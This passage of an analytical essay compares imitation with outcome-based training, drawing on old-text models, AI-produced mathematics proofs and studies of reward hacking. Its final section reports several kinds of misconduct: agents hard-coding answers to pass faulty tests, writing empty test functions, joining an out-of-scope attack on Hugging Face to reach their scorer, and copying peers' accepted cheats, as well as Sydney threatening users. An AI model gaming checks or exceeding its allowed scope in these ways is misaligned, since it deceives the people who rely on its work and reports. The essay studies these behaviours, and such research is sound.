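The model may have gone beyond the concepts in its training text, but with 100 attempts it could easily have succeeded by luck. If a model copying that function wrote a minus sign in 2 percent of its attempts, it would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer. A good check would be to ask for another function of the same shape and see whether the minus sign appears just as often.

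The result shows that a model trained on old text can pick up a little of an unfamiliar notation from its prompt, which is much less than learning to program. It is also only a weak test of Byrnes's claim, because adding, subtracting and ciphers were all familiar in 1930, and only the notation and the idea of a computer program were new.

None of talkie's training rewarded it for correct programs. To make the chat version, the developers first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie to produce answers that Claude rated highly. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The ratings also introduced some modern habits. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote its answers as lists.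 Finally, the developers trained talkie to imitate selected conversations between it and another Claude model.

### Relativity for a model from 1900

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar in a project called Machina Mirabilis, using a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on text published before 1900. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), the journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes what happened when Hla gave the model observations that later led to relativity and quantum theory.

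One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons, but the electrons don't come out with more energy. For that, the light has to be of a higher frequency, toward blue or ultraviolet. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light arrives in packets whose energy depends on its frequency $f$. If it takes an energy $W$ to free an electron, the fastest ones leave with

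$$K = hf - W$$

where $h$ is a constant. If each packet carries 4 units of energy and freeing an electron takes 2.3, the fastest electrons leave with 1.7. Doubling the brightness doubles the number of packets, and so the number of electrons, but each still has at most 1.7.

Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to the idea of packets, but it lacks the link between energy and frequency that explains the observations. Newton had already proposed that light consists of particles, so a model could reach this answer by recombining old ideas. In most cases the model failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics without working out how the observations were related.

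Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a person shut inside can't tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein had this idea in 1907, and it was a large part of his discovery. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that finding such a starting point is the step language models cannot take. He calls this step abduction, which proposes a new explanation, and distinguishes it from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which generalises from many cases. Einstein had too little data for induction, and he couldn't deduce his premises. Zahavy accepts that a modern model might do the deduction if someone gave it those premises. By that standard, a prompt containing the lift already supplies much of the step the test was meant to examine.

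Zahavy's description of the discovery is persuasive, but it doesn't show that a language model is structurally incapable of making a similar one. People also propose explanations by analogy with ones they know, and a model can write down many candidates and discard those that don't fit.

Zhang Jiaxin also reports an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues, who gave a model of orbital motion several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model has learned the concept that would unify those predictions.

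### Small models, bad scans and leaks

Hla's result is limited evidence of what imitation can achieve, because the model was too weak for the task. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared the model, which they list as GPT-1900, with two modern models and with others trained on old text, including their own TypewriterLM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to difficult school science questions and to questions about how an everyday scene continues. For the last column, a modern model rewrote the scenes in old-fashioned prose. Guessing would score about 25 percent in all three columns.

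| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | School science | Everyday scenes | Scenes in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 27.9 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 35.6 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 28.2 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing at school science, so there was no reason to expect it to discover relativity. Writing style explains some of the old-text models' weakness. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, beat talkie by 15 percentage points on the original scenes, but talkie almost caught up when the scenes were in old prose. However, talkie has three times as many parameters. Levine and colleagues also found that talkie's gap to its twin on tests of knowledge roughly halved when they removed questions a person in 1930 couldn't have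 answered. The two models were already similar on basic language and arithmetic.

Poor scans account for some of the rest. The old texts all came from paper, and the usual scanning software garbles the words. In the talkie team's tests, a model trained on such scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer scanning software based on language models makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

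Leaks of later text have the opposite effect and can make a model look prescient. The smaller talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the larger one had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library catalogue dated by their first issue. A volume from the 1960s could therefore enter the training data if its series began in 1890.

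Measured leakage is low. When Luo and colleagues tested the models on historical events, answers from the chat version of talkie showed some knowledge of only 0.9 percent of 1,025 events after its cutoff. But it gave the correct year and details for only about a third of the events before its cutoff, so its training text may cover many things that it can't reproduce when asked. If one token in ten thousand of that text came from later documents, that would be 26 million tokens, or a couple of hundred books. A single popular physics book among them could spoil a test about relativity.

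Tuning can also introduce modern concepts into a model. Luo and colleagues note that Hla tuned GPT-1900 on answers that a modern model had written freely. For TypewriterLM, they allowed only answers built from the words in a passage published before 1914 and a short list of common function words.

People who know the right answer also tend to read it into vague ones. Someone who has heard of photons sees "separate pulses" as almost right, but a physicist in 1900 might have seen nothing in the phrase. Someone who samples many answers and knows what to look for will probably find a few that sound like a discovery.

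### A fairer test

Later releases haven't solved the problem of size. Hla's sibling model *GPT-1905* has the same 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text written up to just before Einstein's 1905 papers. TypewriterLM, released in June, was trained on 54 billion tokens. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), from October, extends the approach to Classical Chinese. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still counted talkie among the largest. The talkie team had hoped to release a GPT-3-level model by the summer. They estimated that well over a trillion tokens of old text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT.

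A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per parameter per token, which gives about $8\times10^{20}$ calculations for GPT-1905, $2\times10^{22}$ for talkie and $3\times10^{23}$ for GPT-3. GPT-3 used the most compute of the three and still couldn't do research. Much of today's models' reliability on hard problems comes from outcome-based training, so a model trained on old text would need that too. University examinations from before the model's cutoff date could supply problems with checkable answers. If the model still fails those examinations after this training, it isn't ready for a test of discovery.

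To test whether a model can arrive at special relativity, researchers have to discard everything printed from 1905 on, which leaves much less training text than a 1930 cutoff would. With the 1930 cutoff, they could test the model on discoveries from the following decade, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of what a machine can compute. They should also date every volume separately.

Researchers could avoid graders' hindsight by asking for numbers instead of ideas. In the photoelectric effect, a model with the right theory can predict how fast the electrons will be at a frequency for which it has no data. Researchers could also change the evidence, so that the prompt describes a world in which, unlike ours, brighter light produces faster electrons. A model that reasons from the observations should then no longer propose that light comes in packets, while one that repeats a leaked answer or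 a phrase it tends to produce still would. A failure wouldn't prove that a model can't go beyond the concepts in its training text, since almost every physicist in 1900 also failed to find relativity.

Teaching a model a new concept in its prompt would test Byrnes's claim more directly than checking whether it can make a historic discovery. Current models trained on old text are poorly suited to this test because they can't read enough at once. GPT-1905 can read 2,048 tokens at a time and TypewriterLM 8,192, while a textbook may have 150,000. A large modern model would be better if one self-contained branch of mathematics were removed from its training text. Researchers could give copies of this model a textbook on the missing branch. One copy would have no room to write, a second could write unlimited notes, and a third would be retrained on its own notes, with and without a proof checker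 to filter them. If the second copy learned to prove new theorems in the missing branch, Byrnes would be wrong about notes. If only the copy retrained on checked notes kept improving, he would be right that such learning needs a test against something outside the model.

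## What AI results in research mathematics show

Nobody has run that experiment with a missing branch of mathematics, but since May 2026 models have solved many problems that no person had solved. The models can't have copied those solutions, but they could have copied the ideas that went into them, and mathematicians disagree about how much the models had to invent.

### The unit distance problem

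In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart when there are $n$ points on a flat plane. Points spaced along a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found that a shrunken grid does better. In a large grid with spacing 1, a typical point has 12 others at distance 5, because $25=5^2+0^2=3^2+4^2$. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about $6n$ pairs. The distance $\sqrt{325}$ occurs 24 times around each point and gives about $12n$. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is about

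$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, so that no arrangement could reach $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, however small.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by constructing such arrangements for infinitely many values of $n$. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In their version, $\delta$ is about $6\times10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since shown that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

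The construction starts from Erdős's grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. In this system 5 is not prime, because $5=(2+i)(2-i)$. Multiplying $2+i$ by itself gives $3+4i$, which is as far from zero as 5 is. Primes that split in this way produce the repeated distances, and Erdős got more repeated distances by using more of these primes.

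The model kept the set of primes fixed and changed the number system. It used a sequence of number fields of increasing degree. Number fields extend the ordinary fractions as the Gaussian integers extend the whole numbers, and the degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one number in the field, which is two for $a+bi$. Each field gives a grid in a space of many dimensions, and projecting part of that grid onto a plane gives the points. The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with the degree. If there were $10^f$ points and $11^f$ pairs, for example, the number of pairs would be the number of points to the power $\log 11/\log 10$, or about 1.04, however large $f$ became. The proof requires fields for which this power stays above 1 by a fixed amount as the degree grows, and number theorists have known since the 1960s how to show that such fields exist.

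OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a program that searches through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the proof in one go, and people then improved the writing with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist and another of the nine, says nobody intervened between the model receiving the problem and producing the solution.

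### Trying approaches and dropping them

OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's written reasoning. Arul Shankar, a number theorist among the nine, reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through a great many ideas from many areas of mathematics. From a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that" onward, it worked methodically toward the proof. In one passage it wrote that the best arrangements can in principle have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree. It raised the possibility that the enormous degree might itself lead to counterexamples, and wrote that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

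This is search in the narrow sense, but the model did it in writing and had no checker to test which approach was working. Each step is also something a mathematician might jot down. Some of the model's choices were poor. It avoided one family of fields because of possible "nuisances", although that family turned out to be slightly simpler to work with, and it controlled many primes where Sawin saw that one was enough. Detours like these make it unlikely that the model was recalling a finished argument. But the record is abridged, so it doesn't show how many approaches the model tried, and Gowers suspects that a lot of additional thinking may lie behind each written step.

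The model's attempt to disprove the conjecture is harder to explain by imitation. Most experts believed the conjecture, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, thinks people had mostly tried to prove it. A model that imitated most mathematicians would have done the same. Outcome-based training may have taught the model that constructions often succeed, but the model may also have copied the minority of mathematicians who like to look for counterexamples.

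### Known tools and a new combination

Alon and colleagues trace the proof's crucial ideas to earlier work by several groups of number theorists. Victor Wang thinks the model's reasoning probably drew on one of those papers. Melanie Matchett Wood notes that the model didn't properly cite closely related work. She also believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's, though nobody had any particular reason to ask them.

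Bloom was surprised by the result, but less so once he learned that it generalised Erdős's own construction. In his view, to find the proof a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Few people met all the conditions. He credits the model with patience and very broad technical knowledge, and says the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

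Shankar wrote that models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas", and Noga Alon called the construction elegant and clever. The case for originality rests mainly on the decision to let the degree of the number field grow. Sawin explains that the natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed number field and use more and more primes, as Erdős did. Any such field gives the same answer Erdős got, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields of limited degree, and made no progress. He had considered increasing the degree but found it "very scary", because such attempts take a long time and often fail. Even so, Shankar considers the finished proof very human.

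Gowers proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, encoded as briefly as possible in $k$ bits, after which the expert needs a time $t$ to complete the proof. Someone without the hints could try every possible series, so the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t$$

Finding a proof that needs ten bits of hints takes about a thousand blind tries, and finding one that needs forty takes about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, his hints are to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number fields of increasing degree while using only small primes. He thinks these hints are fairly short in total, even after allowing for how surprising the first one was. He guesses that a related theorem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved in 2010, would have needed considerably longer hints.

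The nine mathematicians disagree more about how to describe what happened than about what happened. None of them found a concept in the proof that number theorists lacked, and several thought people would have dismissed the path that led to it. A system could find such a path by copying mathematicians' ordinary moves, drawing on every field and working without a break. It would still have to try many approaches and recognise the one that works, and outcome-based training should help most with this.

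### Counterexamples and general proofs

Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture instead. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things until one worked, though he didn't claim that the model had done this.

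Gowers developed the distinction in a blog post on 12 August, after further results. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he observed that nearly all of the most celebrated results had disproved something. You can disprove a general statement by guessing until you find a single case where it fails, but proving it takes an argument that covers every case. Gowers conceded that models can also prove difficult general statements, but said their best proofs did not yet match their best disproofs.

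Gowers thought models lacked a "nose", the sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to give it up. When he worked with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, and by the fifth time this no longer sounded promising. He attributed the problem to training on "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers", which rarely show which attempts people abandoned, or why. Outcome-based training could partly fill this gap left by imitation, since a model then learns from its own failed attempts. But Gowers added that a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning when to stop, and he suggested penalising models for exploring too many dead ends.

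The distinction between imitation and search has limits. A counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is an infinite family of point arrangements, and no computer can count the unit-distance pairs in all of them. The model therefore had to prove a statement about the whole family. Repeated guessing may have led it to the idea, but confirming the idea required a proof.

### Ten problems in August

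Around 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. An internal version of Astra, which was then OpenAI's next major model, produced the solutions. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic structure that finite rearrangements can't approximate. Others were general theorems. One of these gives the largest possible volume, in any number of dimensions, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates.

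Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had spent years on another of the ten problems, and in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls how much this work meant to him. The problem concerns a game that two players who share quantum states can't be sure of winning. It is to determine how fast their chance of winning every round falls when they play many rounds at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds, and the model proved that it falls exponentially. In comments included in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen says the model's proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets past its limits with techniques that are probably known to specialists in a neighbouring field. He found the published reasoning opaque at the decisive point, where it makes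 an intuitive leap without explaining what led to it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the same problems to the company's model Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day. According to Mowshowitz, the two models found essentially the same argument only for the volume problem. If they had been retrieving overlooked solutions from the literature, their arguments should have matched more often. It also seems that models could have solved some of these problems earlier if someone had asked them to.

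Another result from that summer followed hundreds of failed attempts. A staff member at Anthropic who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The staff member mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of certain points known to obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The method it found through this broad search combined a recent series of papers with one from 2000.

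### Hundreds of results in October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 percent of the roughly 4,000 attempted. A typical result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so most didn't need a large team of agents.

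Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so it is hard to maintain that models succeed mainly on problems that a single lucky example can settle. Some of the general theorems were among the most important results in the release. One concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, and the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the theorem limits the error in the predicted number of primes below a trillion to about 30 billion, compared with about a million under the hypothesis. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but the model's paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

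The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks less like recombination. The conjecture implies that for many problems, slightly improving on the standard approximate answer is as hard as finding an exact one. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Proofs in this area usually encode a proposed solution in a very redundant form, so that checking a few random places will expose a false one. The well-known "long code" records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a message, which takes 256 entries for a message of three bits.

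Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward this proof for years, read the paper the night it appeared. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and she compared the code to the work of aliens. It was neither the long code nor the short code that researchers knew. She also found the paper horribly written and thought a more natural code might still give a proof. These were first impressions, and researchers had already studied codes for decades. Even so, this is the clearest expert report of a model inventing a central part of a proof rather than finding it in the literature.

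Two other results in the same release could not have come from a model that only followed majority opinion. In 2007, Aaronson and a colleague asked whether a suitable source of yes-or-no answers would make every operation on a quantum computer easy. Most researchers expected the answer to be no, but the model proved that it is yes. The model also showed that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. It did this without defining the whole numbers within the fractions, the step where people had been stuck.

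### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second, independently written checker also accepted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the communities that maintain Lean and its library have verified the proof.

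Alpöge explains roughly who did what in this collaboration. The work started from an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, but if it vanishes five times at each of them, it has at most 20. A high multiplicity therefore strongly limits the number of points. Testing for multiplicity requires something like differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

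Alpöge saw how two ideas combined in a simplified setting and guided the work to a corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude far outpaced him. It proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", a known construction that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain would have $\sqrt X$ links, or a thousand if $X$ is a million. The suggestion probably didn't come from Alpöge, since he has little mastery of that part of the theory and thought the suggestion alone would amaze mathematicians.

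In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador uses automatic text analysis to compare the proof with four others written in Lean. The proof's steps fall into 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, and 29 percent of the links between steps cross from one field to another. Both figures are the highest of the five. They fit the idea of a wide search through existing mathematics, but a proof this large has more room to touch many fields, and Zador assigned steps to fields by the names of files and results. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue, but his analysis can't support that comparison because it describes the finished proof, not how Claude found it. Alpöge's account describes more analogies than exhaustive trials.

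Zador also writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. That judgement is very early. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas. A working guide by Rubinstein is already 265 pages long but still doesn't prove the main inequality, which it reduces to 13 separate hypotheses.

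Three days after that announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a question open since the 1970s. For a table of numbers with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table with a modest number of additions and multiplications, but the new theorem shows that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower limits on the number of operations. The theorem rules out every possible shortcut, so nobody could have reached it by guessing a single object. Gowers's August comparison between the best proofs and the best disproofs no longer seems to hold. His test, however, was whether a proof would be as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which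 used a method he had never considered.

### Whether the results stay within human concepts

The results up to August fit Byrnes's claim that models had produced no useful new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. Some experts already knew the ingredients of the unit distance and quantum game proofs, and recognised them.

The October and November results are harder to classify. The new code in the Unique Games proof may turn out to be a variation on older codes, or it may be an idea that a whole field takes up. The same is true of the chain of theta lifts. Both use familiar kinds of object, but so do most human discoveries. A new concept counts as a framework when people can use it to do many other things, and nobody has had time to find out whether these two can be used that way.

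New results also show early signs of building on one another. Four other papers in the October release cite the theorem about zeros up to 7/8, and the proof about equations in fractions depends on two more theorems from the same release. Alpöge's timeline begins on the day of that release, when he recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. This is far short of a century of new science in a sealed building. People chose the problems and carried ideas from one project to the next, and Lean provided the outside test that Byrnes thinks such progress needs.

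So Byrnes's claim may still be true in its strict form, but less follows from it than seemed to. Many people had thought that the Riemann hypothesis would require a deep new insight. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a problem like it would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If the proof contains a new type of mathematics, Byrnes is wrong. If it only makes new connections, then recombination goes much further than most people expected, and a model limited to existing concepts can still match the best human problem solvers.

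### What would separate the two kinds of training

We can't tell from these successes whether imitation or outcome-based training produced the decisive steps. The models were trained in both ways, and they also searched extensively while working on the problems. A model surely learned class field theory from text, but either kind of training could have led it to pursue a "scary" idea for many pages.

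Knowing how often models fail would help explain their successes. Wood points out that a published success leaves out the times a model claimed a proof and was wrong. In August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without a solution, and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that there were some. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a fixed set of open problems meant to provide a "denominator" for such claims. The October figure of about 4,000 helps, but it counts problems rather than attempts. If a model solved a problem once in ten thousand attempts, we should attribute the success to selection among attempts much more than if it solved the problem every time.

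Full records of the models' work would help too. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the October results, with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Anthropic published detailed transcripts of the work that followed the 650 failed ideas. Outsiders can use them to see what Claude abandoned and whether a human message changed its direction. For the proofs that depend on one unusual step, it would also be useful to know whether the outcome-based training included similar problems.

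The most informative experiment would test the base model, the version that existed before outcome-based training. OpenAI has measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of compute, and it could do the same for the base model. If the base model always failed, that would show little, because it is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long proof. Researchers should therefore give both versions the written reasoning up to the decisive point and count how often each proposes number fields of growing degree. Suppose the trained model does so once in ten tries. If the base model does so once in a thousand, it could already produce the idea, and training made the idea 100 times more likely, a gain of fewer than seven bits. If the base model never does so in a billion tries, imitation alone would not explain well where the idea came from.

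## What cheating by AI agents shows about the pursuit of outcomes

Cheating is better evidence of what a model aims at than a correct proof is, because a cheat passes a check without being good work. A correct proof is both what a good mathematician would write and what a proof checker accepts, so it is weak evidence of which one the model aims at.

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cheating that earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent for a function that adds two numbers, but the file of tests wrongly gives 6 as the sum of 2 and 3. A correct function returns 5 and fails the test. The agent can report the faulty test, or it can write a function that returns 6 for the inputs 2 and 3 and adds normally otherwise. The second function passes every test, but it isn't what the programmer asked for.

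Outcome-based training can reward cheating as well as real solutions. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small model received full reward if its program passed the real tests or if a test function it had written itself ran without an error. An empty test function therefore earned the same reward as a solution. An imitator should write an empty test function about as rarely as programmers do, while a system that aims at passing should write one whenever that is easiest.

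Since people cheat too, what matters is how often agents cheat, and what makes them start or stop.

### What the agents wanted to know

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers read the written reasoning of many of the agents. The findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

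The investigators had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining. Ninety-seven wanted information about the program that would score them, or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. About 60 percent mainly wanted to understand or reach the scoring program, and about 30 percent mainly wanted to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

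Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation, and they had often worked this out. A conscientious security researcher would have reported the task as broken, but the agents looked for a way to get a passing score. They also expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI had not included such a check. It is hard to explain their efforts as a fixed habit, because they followed from what the agents believed about the scoring.

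But some agents also acted to help others, not only to raise their own scores. Helping other agents was among the labels for 21 of the 100, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. A few of them reasoned that their own chance was already close to zero. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its reasoning combines an interest in the result with an appeal to what the other agents were doing. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behavior.

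### Copying a cheat that worked

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) directly tested the influence of peers in 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each programming problem had one faulty test, as in the example of 2 plus 3. The instructions forbade code written for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

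When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

This looks like imitation, and Vaid points out that people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. The agents could also see in the record a method that worked. But in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents copied a peer's pursuit of a score rather than its code.

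The agents also cheated more when the record showed that the cheat had succeeded. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82 percent did if it labeled the cheat as accepted.

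The best evidence that agents pursue outcomes comes from agents that had nobody to copy. They worked alone, and their instructions said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that had an empty team record and was not told this. Describing the scoring was enough to produce many cheats, although some agents may have read the description as permission. Vaid favours this explanation, partly because agents often mentioned in their reasoning that passing code would be accepted.

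Other results fit copying better. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. A system that chose methods by their results should usually drop one that had just failed. It might still try the cheat if it expected honest code to fail too, and honest code did fail wherever the labels depended only on the visible tests.

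Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which nothing was labelled. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. How much cheating spread depended heavily on the problem, and on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

The model mattered as well. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a capable model doesn't have to behave like Luna. Vaid had no human programmers attempt the same problems, so we can't say whether people would cheat less often than 7 percent, or 94 percent, of the time.

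### The Bing chatbot and later models

Byrnes contrasts this kind of cheating with the behavior of Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Headlines linked in the *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* describe Sydney naming its foes and threatening harm and lawsuits. In his July 2026 essay, Byrnes says developers trained it by imitation alone, with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. He considers it badly misaligned, but in a very human way.

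The threats gained the chatbot nothing, since it could not sue anyone. An angry person might write such threats in an online argument, and a model that predicts human text may do the same. By contrast, looking for information about its scorer can help an agent raise its score. Byrnes thinks later models get some decency from human text and that outcome-based training dilutes it, which fits his claim that outcome-directed systems are ruthless by default.

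The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Byrnes relies on an outsider's reconstruction of Sydney's training, based partly on how little time Microsoft had. Sydney could also search the web and read about its own outbursts, which may have encouraged more of them. It mostly held conversations, which had no tests to cheat on. An imitation-only model might also have cheated if given a faulty test and shown a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

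### Persistence, characters and poor judgement

OpenAI called the main model in the July attack a "highly-persistent internal model". Models could have learned to persist from human text, which contains many accounts of programmers who try one workaround after another until something works. Gui (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation. In *Coding or Cheating?*, he gave coding models from several companies 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. Nearly every model sometimes looked for the existing fix instead of working one out, typically after an honest attempt had stalled and mostly on the hardest problems.

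Gui calls the behavior a "learned shortcut" and thinks models learned it in training environments where developers had accidentally left the answers accessible. He had removed the answers from his own tasks, so looking for them could not succeed. If he is right, these models resemble the small network that kept sending travellers down a flooded road. Training selected the behavior by its results, but the model may not be weighing results when it repeats the behavior. However, the models could not detect that the answers were gone until they looked, so a system that was weighing results might also have looked.

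*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues against explanations based on particular training choices. It reports that models exploit badly specified goals even on tasks they were not trained on, and attributes this to capable models optimising an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The finding weakens the case that cheating is a habit learned on one specific task, but a model may still carry over a habit from similar tasks.

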